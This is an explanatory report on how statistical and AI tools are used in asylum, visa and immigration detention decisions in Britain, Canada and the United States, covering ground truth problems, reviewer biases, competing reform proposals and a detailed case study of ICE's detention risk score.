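# Statistical tools in asylum and immigration decisions, and why oversight of them fails or works

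## How immigration decisions are made and where statistical tools enter

Immigration authorities decide who may enter a country, who may stay, and whom to detain in the meantime. In several countries, officers now do part of this work with software that sorts applications, scores people for risk, analyses their speech or summarises their interviews. Some programs are little more than checklists that an official typed in, while others are large language models, the technology behind commercial chatbots. Lawyers and researchers who criticise the programs fear errors and discrimination that neither the applicant nor the officer can see. Agencies usually reply that a person still makes the decision. *Meaningful human control*, a study from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites such assurances from Australian and British officials. The British officials spoke of a "human in the loop",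 an arrangement in which a person must approve or make each decision after seeing the tool's output.

How much protection that gives depends on what the officer knows and can check, which varies a good deal between asylum claims, visa applications and detention orders.

### An asylum claim from registration to appeal

Asylum is protection a state gives to people who would face persecution at home. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. States that have signed the Convention must not send refugees back into danger.

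A man from the Kurdistan Region of Iraq asked Britain for this protection. His case reached the Upper Tribunal, the higher of the two British tribunals that hear immigration appeals. He said that a land dispute had turned into a blood feud, and that a Mr Mohammed would find and kill him if he returned to any part of the region.

A claim like his starts with registration. An official takes fingerprints and holds a short screening interview about identity, nationality and the journey. The main interview comes later, often through an interpreter. *Asylum interviews*, the staff guidance from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes its purpose as gathering the information that shows whether the person qualifies. A caseworker then compares the account with any documents the claimant has and with the ministry's reports on conditions in particular countries. The Home Office's *Purpose,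 methodology and use* (2026) describes these reports.

The Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023) sets out a two-stage test for claims made since 28 June 2022. The caseworker first asks whether it is more likely than not that the claimant has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and in fact fears persecution because of it. If so, the caseworker then asks whether there is a real risk of harm on return, which is a lower standard of proof, and whether the claimant could find protection or live safely elsewhere in the same country. Under the Home Office's *Drafting, implementing and serving asylum decisions*, the caseworker must record the reasons for the decision, whether the claim is granted or refused.

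The Home Office did not believe the core of the Iraqi man's account and refused him. He appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the evidence and makes fresh findings of fact. The Home Office's representative accepted that he would be at risk in his home area if the judge found his account credible, so the case rested largely on whether the judge believed him.

Appeals change many outcomes. The Home Office granted protection or other leave in 38% of initial decisions in the year to June 2026, according to its *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026). For claims made between 2007 and 2022, appeals and reconsiderations raised the grant rate by 20 percentage points on average. Quinn (2026), reporting for the broadcaster LBC, put the appeals backlog at 80,333 cases at the end of 2025 and the average wait at 63 weeks. People are not liable for removal while they wait,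 according to the Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high*.

The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a Bill that would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority to hear such appeals. The House of Commons sent the Bill to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026. The barrister Adrian Berry argues in *Independent Immigration Appeals Authority (IIAA)* (2026) that legally qualified people should continue to decide these appeals.

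The American system has more routes to asylum. Some people apply to an asylum officer, and others raise asylum as a defence in immigration court while the government is trying to remove them. People whom the government has put into fast-track removal, often at the Mexican border, must also pass a "credible fear" interview by showing a significant possibility that they would qualify for protection (Guirguis, 2026, *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence*).

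### Why credibility carries so much weight

According to the Home Office, a claimant's oral testimony is often the only substantive evidence an asylum caseworker has about that person's need for protection. It lists ordinary reasons why documents are missing: people flee without time to collect them, they cannot safely ask relatives to send them, and those who make threats do not usually put them in writing.

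Caseworkers therefore ask whether the account itself is detailed, consistent and plausible, and whether it fits the country reports and other evidence. The ministry tells them to treat these as indicators, not as conditions a claimant must satisfy. It forbids them to judge credibility by whether someone seems tearful or calm. They must also allow for trauma, shame, age and schooling, any of which can make a true account patchy. A good assessment can depend on small details in the transcript, such as a claimant's explanation of why two dates do not match.

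Refugee claimants usually lose when the decision-maker is in doubt. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, show how this happens in Canada. A claimant there need only show "more than a mere possibility" of persecution, but must first prove that each underlying fact is more likely than not. In many judgments, courts have also applied that stricter test to questions about the future. A woman whose former husband would almost certainly kill her if he found her must then prove that he probably will find her. Because the claimant bears the burden of proof, an undecided decision-maker must refuse the claim, and the evidence is nearly always thin enough for them to call it unclear.

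This gives a tool more influence than its accuracy alone would justify. A warning flag or a doubtful language report can defeat a claim by leaving the officer unsure, even if it doesn't prove that the claimant lied. The effect can last for years. Roberts (2024), writing as an intern at the University of London's Refugee Law Clinic, notes that under British case law a negative credibility finding carries over to any new claim the person makes and any later appeal.

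### Visas and detention

A visa officer works faster than an asylum caseworker, and usually from paper. The applicant fills in a form, pays a fee, gives fingerprints and attaches bank statements or letters from an employer or a host. For a visitor, the officer mainly assesses whether the stated purpose is genuine and whether the person will leave on time. The caseload is also much larger than for asylum. The Home Office granted 2.2 million visitor visas in the year to September 2025, whereas 115,872 people received an initial asylum decision in the year to June 2026.

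A refused visitor in Britain generally has no right of appeal to a tribunal unless the refusal raises a human rights claim, for instance about family life. The person can apply and pay again, or ask for judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was right. Refused visitors to Canada also have to seek judicial review, in the Federal Court. An asylum judge can hear the claimant and reach a different view of the facts, but a judge on judicial review normally cannot. An officer's mistaken inference about a visitor's savings or intentions may therefore never be reviewed by anyone who can replace it.

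A decision to detain rests on a forecast of what a person would do if free. The officer weighs the chance that the person will abscond or harm someone against the case for release, perhaps with conditions such as regular reporting. The officer may have only hours to decide, and the person is already in custody by the time the decision is reviewed. In Britain a detainee can ask the tribunal for bail. In the United States an immigration judge can reconsider custody, but only if the law allows the detainee a bond hearing.

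### Where tools enter, and what kinds there are

Software can come in at almost every step. Just after an application arrives, an agency may triage it, sorting cases into queues that get different amounts of scrutiny before anyone decides them. It may also attach a risk score, a number or grade computed from facts about the person and said to show the likelihood of an unwanted event such as absconding. If officials doubt where an asylum seeker comes from, they can order a language analysis for origin (LADO), which uses the person's speech to judge where they were socialised. Human analysts have long done this work, and software can now do part of it. LADO is still in use in Britain, where the Home Office reissued its guidance, *Language analysis* (2026), in August. After the interview, a text generator may summarise the transcript. Roshan Melwani, a critic of the practice, describes British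 software that reduces an interview to a few paragraphs.

A recommendation tool proposes an outcome or next step, which an officer may accept or reject. Rejecting the proposal is called an override. *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024) compares British, Canadian and American practice. Schwarzmann, a lawyer who represents migrants, prefers the word "recommendation" to "decision" for nearly all such software because people take part at every stage. The word can also make a tool sound harmless. Schwarzmann reports that Canada's immigration department bans tools that refuse applications automatically. A program that only chooses which applications get closer scrutiny does not break that ban, even if it affects who is refused.

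The programs also differ in how they work, and so in how they go wrong:

- **Hand-written rules.** An official writes down conditions, for example that applications from a certain country with no travel history go to a senior officer. Anyone who has the rules can read them and trace a result. They may still be unfair or rest on a hunch.
- **Models learned from past decisions.** An analyst supplies thousands of old files with their outcomes, and an algorithm finds the combination of facts that best reproduces those outcomes. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and it may be too complicated for an officer to follow.
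- **Classifiers that output probabilities.** A program for recognising dialects, say, might give a recording a 70% probability of Levantine Arabic and 20% of Iraqi Arabic. Its developers can train it on recordings of speakers whose background they know, without any immigration decisions at all.
- **Text generators.** A large language model builds sentences by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. Its output is prose, without a score that an officer could compare with a threshold, and its typical faults are a missing detail or an invented one.

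The categories overlap, since many models trained on past decisions also produce probabilities. A probability alone does not determine the decision. Evans Cameron and colleagues compare it to a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet compared with carrying the umbrella. When an agency turns a probability into a "high risk" label, whoever chose the cut-off has already made that kind of judgement.

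### The problem of missing ground truth

Measuring how often a tool errs requires comparing its outputs with the right answers, which statisticians call ground truth. In asylum, the right answers hardly exist. Evans Cameron and colleagues quote a decision-maker who admitted that "we never know if the assessment was right or wrong". If a state grants a claim, they explain, nobody finds out what would have happened to the refugee after a refusal. If the state refuses the claim and removes the person, officials seldom learn what happened next. Even when they hear of harm, they may be unable to tell whether it came from persecution of the kind the Refugee Convention covers.

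Anyone who builds a model from past visa or detention decisions has outcomes only for the people whom officers trusted enough to grant a visa or release. Exit records can often show whether a visitor with a visa went home on time or overstayed, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to do either. Similarly, an agency can learn whether the people it released kept their appointments, but not whether the people it detained would have kept theirs.

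A developer who has no record of the correct answers can use officials' past decisions instead, but officials disagree with one another, and the same official can be inconsistent. Evans Cameron and colleagues report that some Canadian adjudicators accepted all or nearly all the claims they heard, while others rejected every one. One adjudicator reached opposite conclusions within hours, on the same evidence, about members of the same family who feared the same people.

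Denial rates across a whole court system can also change over time. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), from the American data project TRAC, reports that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, after the Trump administration had dismissed and replaced many of them. New judges explain only part of the increase. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the median increase was 28 percentage points. The mix of cases may account for some of that. Even so, models fitted to the 2021 and 2026 decisions could give the same claimant very different chances of asylum, and each could look accurate when tested on its own year.

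Conditions in refugees' home countries sometimes change. Britain granted 98% of Syrian claims at initial decision in the year to June 2025 and 10% in the year after that. The Assad government had fallen in December 2024. Interviewed for *The ‘life-changing’ risks of AI replacing human reasoning* (Tse, 2025), the legal scholar Niamh Kinchin objects to prediction from old files because a refugee claim concerns future danger. In *The Human in the Feedback Loop*, Kinchin (2024) also warns of harmful feedback. If an agency scrutinises one nationality more closely because it refused many people of that nationality before, its officers will tend to find more reasons to refuse, and those refusals then go into the data for the next model.

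Appeals only partly correct the record of decisions. They cover only the people who managed to appeal, and a judge may allow an appeal because of evidence that the first caseworker never saw. Mistaken grants rarely come before a judge. For a model that predicts asylum outcomes, "90% accurate" would therefore mean that it agreed with officials nine times in ten. Tools with narrower tasks are easier to test. Testers can run a dialect classifier on recordings of speakers from known places, or check a summary line by line against the transcript.

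### Two kinds of error and two reviewer biases

A tool produces a false positive when it reports something that is not there, and a false negative when it misses something that is. Most immigration tools screen for something that counts against a person, such as fraud, flight risk or a false claim of origin, so a false positive usually harms an honest applicant and a false negative lets a dishonest or dangerous one through. If a tool instead screens for people who need protection, the labels are reversed, and a refugee it misses is a false negative.

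With a given tool, an agency can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose it sends every visa application with a risk score above 70 for extra checks. If it lowers the threshold to 50, its officers will catch more false applications but also put more honest applicants through extra checks. An error may cause a visitor to miss a wedding or send a refugee back to the people who threatened them.

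An officer who reviews the output is supposed to catch such errors, but psychologists and public administration scholars have described two ways this fails. Automation bias is the tendency to check advice less when it comes from a machine. An officer with this bias might accept every "high risk" label with little checking. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a tool's advice more readily when it matches what one already believes about a group. An officer prone to this might accept the label for applicants from a country they distrust and look for reasons to override it for everyone else.

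The share of recommendations that officers override is hard to interpret on its own. A low share could mean that the tool is excellent or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations, and a high share could reflect careful review or prejudice. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know which recommendations were wrong, but in asylum cases the ground truth needed to establish that is missing.

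### Three layers of oversight

Agencies mention the reviewing officer more than any other layer of oversight. An officer who has time and access to the underlying evidence can reopen the file, ask another question and override the tool. But officers see one case at a time, so someone who handles thirty applications a day cannot tell that a tool flags applicants of one nationality twice as often as applicants of another with the same record.

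The agency holds all the cases, so it can see patterns across them. It can study a tool's risks in an impact assessment, before or during use. It can compare error rates between groups where it knows the right answers, and estimate how often the tool is wrong by checking a small selection of finished outputs, which is called dip sampling. It can also change the cut-off or withdraw the tool. But the agency that tests a tool is normally the one that bought it to clear a backlog, and it decides how much of the result to publish.

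Outsiders make up the remaining layer. Courts and tribunals hear individual challenges, inspectors can examine files on site, and data protection regulators can demand documents and order changes. They have no stake in the tool's success, but they depend on the information that reaches them. A caseworker can give full reasons for refusing a claim without mentioning that software sorted the file or shortened the interview, so a judge who reads those reasons won't know to ask about it. Schwarzmann wrote in 2024 that Home Office policies increasingly referred to such tools, yet none of her clients had ever received notice that the Home Office had used one.

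## What agencies, reformers and opponents each claim

In October 2026, a Home Office spokesperson gave the magazine WIRED the agencies' usual assurance that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and that the AI tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Some reformers think human officers are the weaker part of an immigration system and want well-tested software to do more of the work. Opponents want the software removed, or at least switched off until someone independent has examined it.

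### The agencies: software assists and officers decide

The Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers two text generators, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that answers questions about country policy. Norris (2026), then a Home Office minister, defended the summary tool in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament. Norris wrote that the department had designed it on the "human in the loop" principle, so a caseworker cannot use it to decide a claim. Caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide, and the department still runs its usual quality checks on interviews and decisions.

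If caseworkers follow that rule and read the transcript, a bad summary should do little harm. It is then less clear how the tool saves time, though a summary may help them find their way around a long interview.

The agencies' other main argument is that the tools save time. The Home Office announced wider use of them in April 2025. *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, from the British legal information service EIN, quotes the department's promise to stop asylum seekers being "stuck in limbo at the taxpayers' expense". People in need would get answers sooner, and the government could remove those with no right to stay more quickly. On this view, anyone who objects to the tools has to consider the people still waiting for a decision.

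Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) makes a more careful version of the argument. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department accepts responsibility for everything its AI does and does not let software refuse applications or recommend refusal. Since 2018 it has used machine learning on past decisions to help design systems that pick out straightforward, low-risk applications. In some programmes, automated rules then confirm that the applicant is eligible, and an officer makes the final decision. IRCC considers systems that keep learning on their own generally unsuitable for such decisions, because officials could not easily explain or reproduce their logic.

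The ban on negative recommendations is meant to make any errors favour the applicant. At worst, the department might speed up an application that deserved a closer look. That reasoning does not cover the other applicants, whose files go to officers without a favourable label.

### The reformers: unaided officers are a poor standard

Richard Frankel, a law professor at Drexel University, accepts most of what critics say about government AI, including its errors, bias and secrecy. But he argues in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World* (2025) that human decision-makers have the same faults and are harder to correct. He cites *Refugee Roulette* (2009), in which Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues showed that the outcomes of similar asylum cases depended heavily on which judge heard them, even within the same American office. Evans Cameron and colleagues reported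 much the same of Canadian adjudicators. Frankel also cites research on citizenship applications, in which officials were less likely to approve non-White and Hispanic applicants than otherwise similar White ones. People are not always more transparent than machines either, since American immigration judges rarely write down their reasons for granting or denying bond.

Frankel argues that political pressure makes this worse. American immigration judges work for the executive branch, which can dismiss them at will. In 2025 the Trump administration fired nearly 100 of about 700 judges and, according to press reports that Frankel cites, concentrated on those who granted asylum more often than average. The law has also changed repeatedly, so a woman fleeing domestic violence could have a better or worse chance of protection depending on the year her case came up. In 2014 the Board of Immigration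 Appeals held that some victims of domestic violence could qualify for asylum. One attorney general overruled the board in 2018, another restored its ruling in 2021, and a third reversed that in 2025.

Frankel's remedy is to take some first-level decisions out of human hands. A model has no job to lose, and it would treat the same file in the same way under any president. It could work "almost like an independent agency". Frankel attaches conditions to this:

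- An independent committee should reassess the tool regularly. Congress created such a committee in 2018 for a system that scores the risk of reoffending in criminal justice.
- The government should write the model into a formal regulation, so that officials could change it only after public notice and comment. The Biden administration had issued most of its AI safeguards as mere guidance, which the Trump administration easily revoked.
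- Courts should apply constitutional due process, which may entitle a person to an individual hearing when a tool affects their rights.

Reformers disagree with the agencies about officers' freedom to depart from the software. The Home Office considers this freedom the safeguard, while Frankel argues that it can let in political pressure. The essay's example is a risk score used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports people. The score recommended release more often than officers did, officers overrode it to detain people, and ICE eventually redesigned it to recommend detention more often.

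The same example also shows a weakness in the plan, which is that consistency helps only if the consistent answer is a good one. A government that wants harsher judges has to replace them one at a time, but it can change a model's advice in every case with a single redesign. Formal rulemaking would slow that change but not prevent it. A model also has to apply the law as it stands, so it could not have protected women fleeing domestic violence from the reversals of 2018 and 2025. If its builders trained it on recent decisions, it would reproduce the rise in denials that TRAC recorded.

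Frankel's argument is stronger for routine paperwork. The U visa protects victims of certain crimes who help the American police. Every valid application includes a certificate from a law enforcement official confirming that help. A government witness testified that officials could finish the initial background checks in 15 to 30 days, yet applicants often wait more than two and a half years, many of them unable to work legally. Software could pick out the applications that look genuine and leave the hard ones to officers. Frankel writes that Canada tried a similar division of labour and then abandoned it, but IRCC's strategy describes it as still in use.

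A tool of that kind does not have to judge whether a frightened person is telling the truth. Frankel complains that the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE and the American visa service, has mostly chosen the opposite use. One of its programs scans asylum applications for shared phrases that might indicate fraud. Frankel wants the government to start from human dignity and use AI to help people get what the law already allows them, but admits that this is the least likely of the proposals to catch on.

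### The opponents: a signature does not repair the file

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, has led the campaign against the Home Office's text generators. It mainly objects to what the tools do before a caseworker decides. Its appeal to supporters, *Ban AI tools in asylum decision making*, says that a summary keeps only some of what a person said and that nobody tells the applicant. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), argues that because caseworkers read both tools' text before deciding, requiring a human to sign at the end does not restore a fact that was left out earlier.

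Alsherif and Deen add that caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original material. This is compatible with the minister's assurance that they must read all the evidence, because a caseworker can read a summary and then a transcript without comparing the two line by line. By then, the summary may already have determined which parts of the transcript seem important to the caseworker. Open Rights Group makes a similar complaint about the policy search tool in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). The country notes that the tool draws on are themselves summaries, and the group fears that overstretched caseworkers will rely on a summary of a summary.

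The campaign group Privacy International found more direct pressure in a different Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials and other internal documents that the department released. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Accepting is therefore less work for officials who have a backlog and a target to meet. An agency might fairly answer that it needs reasons for overrides to learn from them or to prevent arbitrary ones, but that would also be a reason to ask for an explanation of some acceptances.

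Opponents also argue that applicants cannot make up for careless review because they lack the means to object. Privacy International spent a year on information requests, and complained to the data protection regulator, before the Home Office explained how IPIC works. The department still would not list the decisions for which the tool makes recommendations, saying that migrants could use the list to game the system. In March 2026, three barristers concluded in an opinion for Open Rights Group that failing to tell asylum applicants about the text generators is likely to be unlawful, as EIN reported. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, said in Open Rights Group's *New report* that people who believe an AI system got their case wrong must be able to learn that officials used it and to challenge its output. He also said that "a quicker wrong decision is not an improvement," in response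 to the argument that the tools would help clear backlogs.

It is harder to tell how much the opponents want to forbid. The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* quotes Sara Alsherif of Open Rights Group calling for an "immediate ban on the use of these tools". In September 2026 the group launched a petition, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, calling for a ban on AI that makes decisions about asylum and immigration. Read literally, that might not cover the summary tool, since the Home Office insists that the tool makes no decisions. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October, calls for suspension, an independent audit and an inspection, with no further use unless the department consults properly and meets its legal obligations. Privacy International asks for publication rather than a ban.

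*Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for Open Rights Group, proposes banning uses such as mass live surveillance of public spaces and strictly regulating other high-risk tools before deployment.

Frankel argues that even a temporary halt, like the one more than 140 American organisations demanded in 2024, is unrealistic because governments have put too much money and momentum behind AI. This prediction about politics doesn't show that a halt would be wrong, and governments do sometimes stop using such tools. The Home Office withdrew a visa-sorting algorithm in 2020 under threat of litigation, according to Privacy International. A more serious difficulty for opponents is that a ban would return every case to officers whose inconsistency Frankel documents, and opponents say little about these officers in their campaign material.

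### Green's proposal: show that oversight works first

Ben Green of the University of Michigan shares the opponents' distrust of the reviewing officer but rejects a general ban. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms, including Canada's federal rules, which require a human to make the final decision in high-risk cases. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. He argued that the policies also make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the junior official who approved the output.

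Green would replace this with "institutional oversight", in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must justify it in writing. It has to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy and respects fundamental rights, and that it improves the decisions people make. If the agency relies on officers to catch errors, it must produce evidence that they can. It may not use an algorithm that fails on rights, suitability or trustworthiness, even if officers review the output. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and it may use the tool only after the justification has been publicly reviewed and approved.

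At present, a critic must usually show that a tool already in use does harm, often without access to the files. Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to meet it before the tool affected any applicant. The Home Office ran and published a pilot of its summary tool, but when Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the tool had just gone live, the arrangements for evaluating it in use were still "being set out". IRCC comes closer to the first stage of Green's proposal because it publishes more algorithmic impact assessments than any other Canadian federal body, though publishing an assessment is not the same as needing approval.

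Green wrote about government in general, and the scheme has a gap when applied to immigration, because most people subject to these tools cannot vote in the country that uses them. If voters want fewer migrants, a legislature might approve a tool that wrongly refuses some of them. The written evidence would still be useful, because a court or a journalist could read it, but public approval would protect applicants less than it protects citizens claiming welfare, for example.

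### Five questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement turns on facts that somebody could check.

1. **Does the advice change outcomes?** The agencies say that their tools only assist. If officers decide the same file differently when the recommendation changes, that description is too modest. If the advice changes nothing, the opponents have less to fear from it, and Frankel has less to hope for.

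2. **Are the outputs reliable?** Frankel's case suffers if tools reproduce the disparities between judges, or replace them with one error that everybody gets. The opponents' case suffers if a tool makes fewer mistakes than unaided officers on a task where the right answer is known.

3. **Do officers catch the errors?** The agencies depend on this more than anyone. Evidence that officers routinely accept outputs which testers know to be wrong would undo their main assurance. If officers working at normal speed found most of the planted mistakes, the opponents would have to give up the claim that review cannot correct a tool, and an agency could offer the result as the proof Green asks for.

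4. **Can applicants object?** In its strategy, IRCC promises people clear information and ways to challenge outcomes. A refusal that rested on a faulty output the applicant had no means of discovering would count against any such promise. If applicants who received their summaries could correct them before a decision, that would favour disclosure over a ban.

5. **Which outside checks work?** Frankel trusts independent committees and formal rules, Green trusts public approval, and Privacy International trusts publication. All of them would be in trouble if agencies published everything, heard the criticism and carried on as before, and the case for a ban would grow. It would shrink if courts or inspectors regularly got faulty tools repaired or withdrawn. Britain's borders inspector may soon add to the evidence: Bot Mutiny relays WIRED's report that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group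 for information about the asylum tools while it chooses its topics for next year.

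## Does a recommendation change what officers decide? The American detention score

ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a recommendation tool, in 2012. It was Frankel's example of software that officers overrode in order to detain people. It is a good case for studying whether advice affects outcomes, because ICE changed the advice several times and researchers have obtained records of what officers decided under the different versions.

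Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, trace the tool to Dora Schriro, a former head of prisons in Arizona who investigated immigration detention for the Department of Homeland Security in 2009. ICE then held about 32,100 people a day, up from 20,000 in 2001, and had no protocol for measuring the risk they posed. Schriro recommended a risk tool like those criminal courts use when deciding whom to hold before trial. There was also a legal reason to want one, because the Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to stop people absconding or endangering others, but not as a punishment.

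*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) describes the tool as a "nudge". The Obama administration expected ICE officers to lean towards detention and hoped a standard score would counteract this. ICE tried the tool in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. It then guided between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year.

ICE kept the scoring rules secret. Evans and Koulish (2020) published them in *Manipulating Risk* after more than six years of information requests and litigation. The Department of Homeland Security at first replied that it had no records of how the tool measured risk. Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and weights, and received none.

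### How points became a recommendation

The tool runs on hand-written rules. An officer first asks about illness, pregnancy, caring duties and other "special vulnerabilities". The software then checks whether the law requires detention, as it does for people with certain criminal convictions or removal orders. Finally, it computes one score for danger to the public and another for flight risk.

The danger score comes mostly from criminal records. Under the first version of the rules, the charge that led to the arrest earned between 2 and 7 points depending on its severity, and earlier convictions added more, with fewer points for old ones. A suspected gang link added 7 points. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence also added 7 points, the same as intentional homicide, although ICE's own table rated drunk driving and domestic violence as low in severity. Charges counted even if prosecutors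 had dropped them, but not if a court had dismissed them.

The flight score relied more on the officer's interview. A person gained points for having absconded before or having no stable address, and lost points for family ties, a settled home, a work permit or a lawyer.

Cut-offs turned each score into low, medium or high, and a grid of the nine combinations gave one of four results:

- release under supervision;
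- detain, but allow release on bond, a sum of money that the person forfeits by failing to appear;
- detain without bond;
- "supervisor to determine", which meant that the tool made no recommendation.

If the result was detention with bond, the tool also proposed a bond of $1,000 per point. A person with 12 points for danger and minus 3 for flight risk would get a proposed bond of $9,000.

The officer then recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision. The supervisor's screen showed the risk levels and the recommendation, but the supervisor did not have to look at the facts behind them. A supervisor who went against a recommendation had to write down why, but one who received "supervisor to determine" could detain or release without giving a reason.

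People with a vulnerability usually fell into that last group unless the law required their detention. Koulish and Evans's analysis of national records for 2012 to 2016 shows how supervisors used that freedom. A vulnerability made release more likely, by 22 percentage points in their more detailed sample. But ICE still detained 63% of the 27,345 people its officers had identified as vulnerable.

Evans and Koulish also found what looks like a clear legal mistake in the program. It classified people facing deportation for violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not made detention mandatory on that ground. A supervisor who trusted this label would have had no reason to consider bond, and the person would have been told in writing that no judge could review the decision.

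### One man under three versions of the rules

In an invented case, police stop a man for driving without a licence and ICE takes him into custody. He has one traffic conviction from two years earlier. He entered the country without permission in 2010, has lived at the same address for more than six months with his wife and their American-born child, and has a lawyer but no valid identity document. He isn't subject to mandatory detention and has no listed vulnerability.

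Under the first rules, the new charge gives him 2 points for danger and the old conviction another 2. His total of 4 is the highest score that still counts as low. For flight risk, he gets minus 1 each for living with family, the address and the lawyer, and minus 2 for the citizen child. His total of minus 5 counts as low, and the tool recommends release. Without the lawyer he would have scored minus 4, a medium flight risk, and the tool would have left the decision to the supervisor.

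| Rules in force | Danger | Flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2013 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| From January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −10 (low) | Supervisor to determine |
| From February 2015 | 0 (low) | −3 (low) | Release |

In January 2014 ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 to 3, so the same two traffic offences made him a medium danger. His family and home counted for more than before, but that could not restore the release recommendation. In February 2015 ICE stopped giving points for most traffic offences, and he was low risk again.

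Under the 2015 rules, entry without permission after 1 January 2014 was worth 14 flight points by itself. If he had crossed the border in February 2014, with the same wife, child and address, he would have scored 11, well inside the high band. The tool would then have referred him to the supervisor, and one moderately serious offence would have been enough to change that to a recommendation to detain him without bond.

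### Why ICE kept editing the rules

Soon after the national launch, ICE found that supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. The most common reason was that the tool recommended bond for people in fast-track removal, whom supervisors wanted to detain without bond. The second was drunk driving, because some field offices detained everyone arrested for it and others set a standard bond of $25,000, whatever the tool recommended.

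ICE headquarters rewrote the scoring rules instead of telling field offices to follow the score. In January 2014 it told the offices that the new rules would fit better "with the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by officers, and that it expected fewer overrides as a result. Evans and Koulish found no sign in the documents that ICE had checked whether people rated as low risk had gone on to offend or abscond after release.

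Some of the 2014 edits made the tool more lenient. ICE reduced the points for petty theft and illegal re-entry, and the tool began to recommend release for people scored as low danger and medium flight risk. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) examined people in the New York City area whose detention the law did not require. The share of them released rose from 19% in 2013 to 26% in 2014. These edits may have contributed, but the mix of people arrested could also have changed.

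The February 2015 edits followed President Obama's announcement that enforcement would concentrate on serious offenders and recent arrivals. Date of entry replaced most of the older measures of flight risk, and a history of absconding no longer counted. The released files contain no evidence that recent arrival predicted flight, though it might have justified prioritizing someone for deportation.

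The 2015 version also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Supervisors in New York set bond in 559 cases in 2014, 45 in 2015, and seven between 2016 and mid-2019. The few later cases suggest that supervisors could still set bond, but they almost never did once the tool stopped recommending it.

In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE also removed the release recommendation. After that, the tool would not recommend releasing the man in the example even if he received the lowest possible score.

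### What happened when release disappeared

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the 2017 edit as a natural experiment. It is usually hard to tell whether officers follow a recommendation or would have made the same decision without it, because the recommendation and the officers' own judgment are based on the same facts. The edit changed the recommendations suddenly, but the people ICE arrested shortly before and shortly after it should have been much alike. A gradual change in who was arrested therefore can't easily explain an abrupt drop in releases at that point.

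Hausman found that the edit cut releases from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. On a caseload of 350,000 a year, that would mean about 17,500 fewer releases. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations almost as often as before, even though it now recommended detaining people whom the earlier version would have recommended releasing. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

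That last result matters for the claim that a human decides. Both an officer and a supervisor took part in ICE's decisions, and after the edit, supervisors more often stopped officers from being lenient. An officer who disagreed with the score therefore had a harder time persuading a supervisor.

The study gives strong evidence that removing the release recommendation changed decisions. It is less clear that officers were deferring to the software. Everyone in the agency could see that headquarters no longer wanted the tool to propose release, and officers may have treated the change as an order. A laboratory experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the score. The distinction matters little to the person in custody, but it affects the remedy, because training officers to question a computer will not help if they are obeying their superiors.

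### The officers had objected first

Koulish and Calvo describe influence running the other way. They studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, covering 19 versions of the tool, and counted how often officers recorded dissent. Under a version in use around the 2012 election, officers dissented in about 33% of cases that the tool rated as low danger and 18% of those it rated as high. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, they dissented in about 20% of low-danger cases and less than 2% of high-danger ones.

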